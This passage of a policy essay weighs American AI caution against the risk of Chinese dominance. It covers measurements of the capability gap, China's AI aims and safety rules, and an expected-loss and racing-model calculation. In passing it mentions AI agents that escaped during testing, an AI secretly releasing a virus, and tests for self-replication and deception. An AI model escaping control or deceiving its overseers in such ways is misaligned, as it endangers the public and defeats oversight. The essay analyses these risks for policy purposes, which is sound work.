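The case against an American slowdown depends on China being close behind and also seeking AGI. If Chinese developers were three years behind, US companies could test each model for months and still lead. If Beijing mainly wanted better factories, reaching AGI a little later would harm the United States less than the USCC feared. The argument that an American victory would make AI safer also assumes that Chinese developers are more careless. The official documents assert these claims much more often than they support them.

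### How testers turn scores into months

A tester scores many models on one scale. For a Chinese model with score *C*, the tester finds the first date on which an American model scored at least *C*. The lag is the time since that date.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On November 4 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, simply because 29 more days had passed. The lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, so anyone who wants to report a small lag can quote the figure from release day.

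The figure also depends on how fast the leaders are moving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight ones could, and the closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months. The lag was therefore

5.5 × log₂ 1.74 ≈ 4.4 months.

If the closed models' doubling time fell to three months, the same difference in ability would be a lag of only 2.4 months. A shrinking lag can therefore mean the leaders have sped up. Mozilla also found that open-weight models were doubling their task length every 3.9 months. If neither group's doubling time changed, the open-weight models would close the gap in about 11 months.

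Scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale. It gave the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, a score of 145, with a plausible range of about 143 to 147. American models passed the bottom of that range in March 2025 and the top in July, so the lag could have been anywhere from four months to more than seven.

### The gap in late 2026

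According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Moonshot's Kimi K3 then seemed to narrow the gap in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) made the stronger claim in its headline but acknowledged that newer American models might restore some of the lead. Nathan Lambert of the newsletter Interconnects thought the gap, previously debated at six to nine months, had shrunk to perhaps three to five.

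In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its main index. On the old version, the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader. On the new one, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind, scoring 46 to Claude Opus 5.5's 58. The Chinese models hadn't become worse, but 60 percent of the new index rests on tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train on.

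By early December the gap was 18 points. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a commentary on why American models have pulled ahead again, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (2026) reported scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the highest-ranked Chinese model, in twelfth place. Qi thought the new tests were fairer because they measure long, difficult work in software and science.

| Source | Period | Comparison | Gap |
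|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to the end of 2025 | Chinese and US models | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Early 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months on average, or 8 points |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | About 8 months |
| Interconnects | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the best US models | 3 to 5 months |
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days |
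| Qi | Early December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the top model | 18 points (47 against 65) |

Comparisons of open-weight and closed models roughly indicate the gap between the US and China, because the leading closed models are American and the leading open-weight models have mostly been Chinese.

The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement in the table. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI's relatively large estimate also relied partly on private tests. Some Chinese developers may be training for the public tests, or the private ones may be harder and so separate strong models better. Either way, private tests are the better guide to how models perform on tasks their developers didn't prepare them for.

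The gap also varies by skill. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every other model that Artificial Analysis measured on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. On scientific research tasks, which matter more for a race to automate research, it scored 34 percent, against 63 percent for the best American model.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 percent in October, "the lowest on record". That figure means little unless readers know which index it is based on. On the December scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 28 percent below the leader.

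The House committees that investigated Chinese models in 2026 made a narrower claim about hacking. The House Homeland Security Committee cited an American developer's finding that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The committee concluded that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. A five-month gap is only slightly shorter than six months, but the estimate fits the UK institute's measurements.

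Chinese developers appear to be three to five months behind American ones on familiar tests and perhaps eight months or more behind on new ones. Both estimates cover only released models. American companies have stronger unreleased models, and Chinese companies may too.

### What copying and chips do to the figure

Part of the Chinese score comes from distillation, which means training on the answers of stronger American models. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, SCSP, the group that Schmidt funded to carry on the NSCAI's work, collects Anthropic's accusations that four Chinese companies had at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

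These counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. They also don't track model quality very well. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba and about 3.4 million to Moonshot, which made the best Chinese model. The counts cover different periods, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that copying explains only part of China's progress. SCSP itself says that benchmark scores can't separate copied progress from Chinese engineering.

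In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued that the current lag is a poor guide to policy because copying ties Chinese progress to American progress. They wanted to know what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. That depends on how much Chinese ability comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and how much comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and spying. The domestic part would keep growing during an American pause. Much of the rest would slow down, though Chinese companies could use the pause to catch up with models already on sale.

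Nobody has measured the two shares, but recent events give a hint. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Z.ai had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind at release. If its successor also started two months behind but took a year to arrive, Moonshot's lag just before that release would be about 14 months instead of eight.

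Both claims come from anonymous sources, and other Chinese companies might fill the gap. Scarcity also pushes developers to be more efficient. In November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and the company says it performs like models three or four times its size. Still, the report is fairly good evidence that the lag partly depends on American decisions about copying and chips.

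Qi raises the possibility that the lead will grow by itself. If the best models speed up AI research, the companies that have them will improve fastest, and a lead of a few months could become a year. That would support the NSCAI's old claim about first-mover advantages, and this mechanism fits AI research much better than the example of online platforms did. But Amodei wanted to slow this same process with his waiting period.

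### AGI or adoption

The best evidence that China's leaders want AGI is a few words from April 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policymaking body, told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators often render this as AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which would include an ordinary chatbot. A month later, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which mostly concerned computing power, data and uses for large models.

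Chinese companies are much clearer about what they are racing for. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called it Alibaba's main objective in February 2025 and was talking about superintelligence by September. But Chinese companies have fewer resources than the largest American technology companies. Alibaba planned to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, or around $18 billion a year, while Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent and Meta spent an average of nearly $90 billion each in 2025.

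The Chinese government's main AI plan focuses on adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for the "AI+" initiative, covering industry, science, consumer products, public services and government. The guidelines call for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. They set no date for reaching AGI or passing the best American model.

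China is giving robots similar attention. In October 2025 the party's proposals for the next five-year plan listed "embodied AI", meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, among the industries that should drive future growth. China starts from a strong position, having installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this pattern to constraints on the industry as well as to Beijing's priorities. If Chinese developers compete on price and practical use because they lack chips, they might turn to larger models once they have enough. If they do so because the government prefers adoption, more chips would mostly lead to more AI in factories and offices.

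Beijing's actions suggest that the preference is at least partly real. In 2025 it discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, which would be odd if it thought a decisive advantage was within reach. It has also let companies publish the weights of their best models, giving rivals the results of their work. A secret program is still possible, but a large one would need chips and researchers that Chinese companies already struggle to find, and no US body has published evidence of one.

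The House investigation found a different ambition, which is to gain influence abroad through AI. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the two committees began work in April 2026. Their staff examined documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, and received classified briefings.

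The same report says leading Chinese developers are losing large sums and are supported by state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power. Some of their new licenses require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The committees interpret this as a plan to win customers with low prices and charge them more once they depend on the product.

That reading is plausible, but a quotation from academy researchers isn't government policy, and companies everywhere sell at a loss to win customers. Open weights are also poorly suited to locking in customers, because a business that has downloaded a model can usually keep using that version. It depends mostly on future versions and on tools built around the model. The committees report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Doing so would suggest that its aims had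 changed.

The evidence thus fits the AI Action Plan's description of a race for the largest ecosystem much better than the USCC's description of a race to AGI. The downsides of American caution differ between the two races. Testing a top American model for two extra months would lose few of the customers who choose Chinese models for their price. A cheap American open-weight model would win back more of them.

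### China's rules on AI safety

In one respect, China regulates AI more strictly than the United States does. Since August 2023, companies that offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register the service. Regulators had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks for companies to test, covering forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights and unreliable answers.

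Most of this has little to do with AI catastrophe. A model can refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and still help someone attack a power grid. The 2023 rules also exempt companies and research institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover training and internal testing, which is when several of the American agents escaped in the summer of 2026. A Chinese laboratory could have a similar accident with a model that no regulator had assessed.

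Chinese official writing on catastrophic risk has become more specific. Xi told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for early warning and emergency response systems. In September 2025 a national standards committee published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns of AI escaping human control and of models that spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. These warnings go further than anything in the AI Action Plan.

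But the framework is voluntary. Amendments to China's cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026 call for better risk monitoring and safety supervision of AI, but do not specify which tests a frontier model must pass. The Chinese and American governments have both identified serious dangers and left most decisions about them to developers.

China's political system could let the country act faster if its leaders became worried. Regulators can take a service offline without waiting for a new law, and companies have little chance of resisting. But that power is useful only if officials learn of a danger in time, and they answer to a party that wants AI used throughout the economy within a few years.

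### What Chinese companies do

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), signed commitments through an industry alliance to set up safety teams and test their models for dangers. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework that covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and sets "red lines" that a model must not cross. The laboratory also tested Chinese and foreign models for abilities such as self-replication and deception. None crossed a red line, though several reached a lower warning level.

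Leading Chinese companies have done less to bind themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai promised to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025, but it missed the deadline. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded eight developers on safety. DeepSeek and Z.ai got a D and Alibaba a D minus. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C plus, but xAI and Meta also got a D. The grades suggest that a few American companies are more careful than the Chinese ones, but not all. They rely heavily on what companies publish, so they may miss private precautions.

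CAISI's tests of Chinese models' safeguards support the same conclusion, though Z.ai's short delay in releasing the GLM-5.3 weights was an improvement. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that once a model's weights are public, someone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

The committee also described attacks that breached several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. It cited public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. China's registration rules offer no protection against such attacks, because they govern services inside China and the attacker only had to download the software.

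Compliance with the domestic rules is uneven too. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, regulators acted against more than 3,500 AI apps, agents and other products for violations that included operating without registration. So officials do enforce the rules, but thousands of products had been breaking them. Most were small services, so the campaign is weak evidence of whether Moonshot or Alibaba would follow a rule on frontier models.

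### Proposals for other countries

The US and Chinese governments are now both concerned about AI's risks, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (September 2026). China has made the larger proposals. In October 2023, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which calls for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have an equal say. Li Qiang's 2025 proposal for a world AI organization followed from it.

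These proposals would give China influence while requiring few concessions from it. They emphasize the United Nations, national sovereignty and access to technology for poorer countries, and they oppose the export controls that hold Chinese companies back. They include no inspections of Chinese laboratories. When about 60 countries endorsed a nonbinding blueprint for the military use of AI in Seoul in September 2024, China declined to join. Like American policymakers, Chinese officials seem more willing to discuss risks in general than to accept limits on particular systems.

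### Which versions of the premise hold up

China is close enough that the United States could lose its lead in released models during a long American pause, at least if Chinese companies kept their access to chips and to existing American models. Testing a model for a few more weeks would still leave American developers ahead on nearly all of these measurements, with a larger lead on the private tests. Hacking is the exception, because the gap there is short and some Chinese models are free to download.

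Several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. Their government's published plans and its treatment of Nvidia's chips suggest that it is focused on adoption of AI, and the evidence doesn't show that it is running a crash program to reach AGI first. Its priorities could change quickly, particularly if Chinese leaders conclude that American models have begun to improve themselves.

China's leading AI companies have weaker published safeguards than Anthropic and OpenAI, so the claim that China would be more careless is true in that respect. The claim has much less support as a comparison of the two countries, because neither government requires a developer to show that it can control a model before training a more capable one.

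## The tradeoff as a calculation

If Chinese developers are only months behind, American caution raises the risk that they take the lead. Whether a particular precaution is worth that risk depends on how bad it would be to lose the lead or to have a serious AI safety failure, and on how much the precaution changes the odds of each. None of the five documents estimates these quantities, and no official US body seems to have published estimates since. A calculation with invented numbers shows which estimates people disagree about, though it can't settle whether the precaution is worthwhile.

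### Expected loss

A simple version needs four quantities:

- *p* is the chance of an AI catastrophe.
- *q* is the chance of rival dominance if there is no catastrophe.
- *C* is the loss to the United States from a catastrophe.
- *R* is the loss to the United States from rival dominance.

The expected loss is

pC + (1 − p)qR.

Now suppose a cautious step, such as a longer period of testing, lowers *p* by *a* and raises *q* by *b*. The expected loss becomes

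(p − a)C + (1 − p + a)(q + b)R.

Subtracting the second expression from the first shows that the step pays when

a(C − (q + b)R) > (1 − p)bR.

The left side is the benefit of making a catastrophe less likely. It is a little smaller than *aC*, because a country that escapes catastrophe may still end up under rival dominance. The right side is the harm from giving China a better chance.

In this example, *C* is 100, so *R* is a percentage of the loss from a catastrophe. Before the step, *p* is 5 percent and *q* is 10 percent. The step lowers *p* by 2 percentage points and raises *q* by 10 percentage points.

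| R | Benefit of caution | Cost of caution | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.96 | 0.95 | Caution |
| 20 | 1.92 | 1.90 | About even |
| 50 | 1.80 | 4.75 | Speed |

As a rule of thumb, caution is worthwhile if *a*/*b* is larger than *R*/*C*. Here the step removes one point of catastrophe risk for every five points of dominance risk it adds, so it is worthwhile only if rival dominance is less than about a fifth as bad as a catastrophe.

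The starting value of *q* hardly matters. Raising it from 10 to 30 percent lowers the break-even value of *R* only from 20.2 to 19.4. The decision depends much more on how far a given precaution would change China's chances of winning, though official documents argue at length that China might win.

The starting value of *p* matters more, because a good safety measure probably removes a share of the risk rather than a fixed number of percentage points. Estimates vary widely. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, and a forecasting group's estimate of 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, uses 75 percent as an example of the risk if companies go at full speed from automating coding to outdoing top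 experts at nearly everything. Roussel and colleagues set the risk from racing at 15 percent. These figures describe different events over different periods, so averaging them would not make sense.

If a step removes 40 percent of the risk and still adds 10 points to *q*, the break-even values are:

| p before the step | Reduction in p | Caution pays if R is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 points | 4 |
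| 5% | 2 points | 20 |
| 15% | 6 points | 62 |
| 25% | 10 points | 105 |
| 75% | 30 points | 353 |

At 25 percent and above, rival dominance would have to be worse than the catastrophe itself to justify speed.

### What the four positions assume

Each way of relating the two aims amounts to a claim about *a* and *b*.

| Position | Values it needs | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| More safety means a smaller lead | *a* and *b* are both positive | The answer depends on *R* |
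| Safety helps win the race | *b* is zero or negative | Caution pays whenever it reduces risk |
| Winning is a safety measure | *a* is zero or negative for any step that costs part of the lead | Caution never pays |
| No conflict mentioned | *a* is treated as zero | Speed wins for any positive *R* |

The Action Plan's choice of speed over rules makes sense in the first row if *R* is large, or if the rules it removes did almost nothing for safety. The USCC's proposal fits the last row. The middle two positions simplify the calculation by fixing the sign of one number, but that sign can differ from one measure to the next. For example, testing a model for data leaks may well win customers, but a six-month halt in training won't.

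*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that fear of falling behind a rival could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Suppose they could cut *p* from 15 to 5 percent by letting *q* rise from 10 to 20 percent. Under the rule, refusing makes sense only if they put *R* above 95, which means they think living under rival dominance would be nearly as bad as the catastrophe.

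### How large are C and R?

Economists normally put a dollar value on *C* by using the value of a statistical life. The federal government generally uses $10 million, according to an article on the economist Charles Jones from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026). For 340 million Americans, that comes to $3,400 trillion. A 1 percent chance of all of them dying would be an expected loss of $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. Jones concludes that even a 1 percent risk justifies economically large measures.

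On that scale, *R* = 20 means $680 trillion. If Chinese dominance cost the United States a tenth of its output forever, the loss would be about $3 trillion a year. At a 3 percent discount rate, that is worth $100 trillion today, which gives an *R* of only about 3. *R* reaches 20 only if the loss includes harms such as a lost war or the end of self-government. Officials fear those harms, and they could be right to, but then the case for speed rests on them and not on market share or technical standards.

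The comparison changes if the catastrophe is smaller. An engineered pandemic that killed 1 percent of Americans would cost $34 trillion by the same method, and the loss from a permanent drop of a tenth in output would be about three times as large. Two people who agree about China can therefore disagree about racing because one pictures a terrible attack and the other pictures extinction.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the dollar cost of published scenarios. It puts the cost of one, in which an AI system secretly prepares and releases a deadly virus, at $100 trillion to $140 trillion. This estimate assumes a death rate near the lower end of the Black Death's and values each life at $50,000. At the federal government's value of $10 million per life, the total would be 200 times as large.

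There is even less evidence for *R*. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a country 1 point for surviving and another 4 for controlling the outcome, which puts *R* at 80 on a scale where *C* is 100. He says no evidence guides these values. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats defeat by a rival as exactly as bad as catastrophe, then concedes that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. That seems right, and it means *R* should be below 100 when the catastrophe is extinction, but we can't tell from this how far below.

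### How a race raises the risk

So far, *p* has had a given starting value that only caution changes. In a race, it also depends partly on how the competitors behave. Most later work on this builds on the model introduced in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013).

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

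A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. Here *e* is enmity, which plays the same role as *R*/*C*. At *e* = 1, another team's success is as bad as a disaster. The break-even case above, with *R* at 20, corresponds to *e* = 0.2.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so every team chooses

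s = µ/(en),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the best team always wins, and its lead Δ over the second team decides how careful it can be. The second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ. It would then get about *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win. It is indifferent when

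s = Δ/e.

A team with a lead of 0.3 can therefore maintain a safety level of only 0.3 against a bitter enemy (*e* = 1), but 0.6 if enmity is half as strong. If the leader took more care, the second team would gain by reducing its own safety level to overtake it.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* = 1, meaning that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the least to the most capable:

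| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. The risk also falls as *µ* rises, because skill then counts for more relative to cutting corners. Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know their relative positions, because a team that can't see a rival close behind has less reason to take chances. Taken literally, this is an argument against measuring the gap with China. But in this model a leader that learns its lead is larger than *e* can be completely safe, so good intelligence helps when the rival is far behind.

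These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that teams choose once and can't negotiate, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. The formula for teams that know only their own capability also looks unreliable when enmity is low. It gives two teams with no enmity a one-in-three chance of disaster, even though neither would gain anything by cutting corners.

In the model, talk of "global dominance" can do harm. If each side convinces the other that losing to it would be intolerable, *e* rises on both sides and both take more risks. The model also applies within a country, since *n* can count companies. In Gan's paper on competing labs, which assumes a 75 percent risk at full speed, three American labs take 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on their research would stretch this to 69 months and cut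 the risk to about 6 percent. If only one lab slowed down that much, the risk would fall only to 57 percent.

### A careless rival

The 69-month pace does not account for competition from China. In his companion paper on agreements, Gan finds that a Chinese program moving at full speed would overtake labs moving that slowly after about 14 months. If Chinese developers were also more careless than American ones, slowing American labs for safety could increase the overall danger.

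Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 5 percent if American developers lead and 10 percent if Chinese developers do, and that China has a 10 percent chance of leading. The overall risk is 5.5 percent. Now suppose a precaution halves the American risk but doubles China's chance of leading to 20 percent. The overall risk falls to 4 percent, so the precaution still helps, though less than it would if China's chance of leading hadn't changed. The precaution would stop helping only if the risk under Chinese leadership were at least 25 percent, five times the original American risk.

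Anthropic's *2028* (2026) offers some evidence of a difference. It reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results by 2025, and that none had disclosed tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Even setting aside Anthropic's commercial interest in chip controls, this evidence mostly concerns disclosure and misuse. It doesn't show whether Chinese developers are 1.2 times or five times as likely to lose control of a system.

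In Gan's model, either country can cause a catastrophe, so a rival can be dangerous even when it is behind. If the leader slows down late, when its systems are already very capable, the follower catches up and both countries run dangerous projects at once. When the model included a racing Chinese program, a rule that made American companies do research with older models raised the global risk from 80 to 87 percent, and a monthly ceiling on risk raised it to 97 percent. The first rule resembles Amodei's waiting period.

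That result depends on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes safely, for example because its AI can defend against the other's. If both programs have to run to completion, racing carries a 99 percent risk in Gan's model, and the rule on older models lowers it to 97 percent. The ranking of policies therefore depends on whether a winner could protect the world from the runner-up, which no official document discusses.

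### Spending a lead on safety

The best argument for treating a lead as a safety measure is that the leader can slow down without being overtaken and use the time to learn how to control its systems. Anthropic adds that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent checks and make governments reluctant to regulate. Armstrong and his coauthors' result for a known lead, *s* = Δ/*e*, implies the same.

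How much time a lead buys depends on copying, because a follower has less and less left to copy once the leader stops. In Gan's simplest case, if *u* is the ratio of the follower's copied progress to its own, the time it needs to catch up with a halted leader is

lead × (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

China would take six months to close a six-month lead if none of its progress were copied, 8.3 months if half were, and about 12 months if four-fifths were. AI Futures Project likewise estimates the raw lead at four to eight months and the catch-up time at about a year. Gan's figure for the copied share, 81 percent, comes partly from that one-year estimate.

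In the same group's example, the risk falls from 75 to about 40 percent if independent assessors judge each company's risk and the government caps it, and the United States stays ahead. These figures are guesses, and the group says it is highly uncertain. But with numbers like these, caution would be the better choice even if it made Chinese dominance certain, as long as *R* was below about 61.

The benefit is even larger in Gan's model, where a 12-month American pause devoted to safety research cuts the global risk from 80 to 29 percent. Here too, the benefit depends almost entirely on what happens after the first country finishes. If the Chinese program continues to completion, the same pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent.

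It is also unclear whether a year is enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied that getting the risk very low would take many years, far more than the American lead allows. He estimated that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic hopes tighter chip controls and a crackdown on copying could widen the lead to between 12 and 24 months, which might be enough for the reduction Amodei described but not, by Lifland's account, to get the risk very low.

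A government also has to use some of its lead for safety. If it responds to every gain by trying to get further ahead, the only safety benefit is whatever comes from feeling less hurried.

An agreement with China would remove much of the disadvantage of slowing down, since *b* stays small if both sides stop. Gan finds that a 24-month joint pause would bring the risk down to 7 percent if the danger ends with the first safe arrival. But computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the time a cheater needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. With his invented payoffs, the agreement would stay worthwhile for both countries for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend that to almost 32 months.

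### Measures that lower both risks

Some precautions make *a* positive and *b* negative, so they are worth taking whatever *R* is. Securing models against theft is the clearest case, since it protects them from both criminals and the Chinese government.

AI Futures Project points out that no American company can currently keep out a determined government, so if the United States races to superhuman AI, China might get it almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security could therefore leave the United States with a larger lead where it matters most. In Gan's model, the follower takes about three months longer to catch up if knowledge leaks to it at half the rate. If American developers use the extra time for a longer pause, the global risk falls from 29 to 18 percent.

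*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government assistance, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing model weights. Strict security also slows down researchers, who can no longer share work freely, but this harm is probably small compared with losing the model.

Other measures lower *p* and leave *q* almost unchanged. DNA screening doesn't slow AI developers, and testing and reporting rules slow them only slightly. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that safety laws might add 1 to 2 percent to the cost of training. That would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. If computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the difference is about five days. At *R* = 20, a rule that raised *q* by a tenth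 of a point would be worthwhile if it lowered *p* by at least about a fiftieth of a point.

The estimate covers rules like those already proposed, not an order to stop training. The government can at least prepare for bigger steps without giving up much. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that it should avoid overregulating now while building the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. The think tank IFP recommends using the talks with China to draw up joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them. Its *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* acknowledges uncertainty about whether slowing AI research is worth the downsides, so it recommends that any intervention target only serious and irreversible harms.

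Measures like these are a useful check on officials' motives. A government may turn down a six-month pause because it thinks *R* is large, but that can't explain leaving model weights poorly guarded.

### Objections to the sum

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) objects to picturing AI as a throw of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. This is a good objection to debates about *p* alone, but it is less of a problem for the rule, because *a* measures what a choice changes.

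A more serious difficulty is that *R* is largest in the same circumstances in which *p* is high. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a feedback loop of AI improving AI could quickly create a decisive lead, but would also make it more likely that humans lose control. Suppose that *p* is 1 percent and *R* is 5 with gradual progress, while *p* is 25 percent and *R* is 60 with explosive progress. A step that removes 40 percent of the risk and adds 10 points to *q* is narrowly not worth taking in the gradual case and clearly worth taking in the explosive one. Averaging the two cases first would hide this difference. Racing would then be the worse choice in the explosive case, which is also the prospect that makes officials most eager to race.

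The outcomes are also vaguely defined. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which abilities a country must be ahead in to count as the leader, by how much, and for how long. Without an answer, it isn't clear what *q* is the probability of. Treating each outcome as all or nothing is less of a problem, because one can adjust the probabilities to account for milder versions.

Expected values also leave out attitudes to risk. Lawfare published an argument that near parity makes racing less valuable, because each country has to take the possibility of losing seriously and the gap between the best and worst outcomes widens. A risk-averse government should then want to end the race. But a close race may be the hardest to leave as well as the worst to be in, since Roussel and his coauthors found that the temptation to cut corners is also strongest near parity.

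The sum also counts only American losses. An AI catastrophe would probably hurt every country, while dominance by a rival would hurt some and might benefit China. A calculation for the whole world would therefore usually favor caution more strongly.

Finally, anyone can get the answer they want by choosing *R*. Moving it from 10 to 50 reverses the decision in the worked example, and no measurement rules out either value. But officials who refuse to write down a number still imply one through their decisions. If they reject a precaution that would cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points because it would raise the chance of Chinese dominance by ten, they are treating dominance as more than a fifth as bad as catastrophe. Congress could ask them to justify that judgment.
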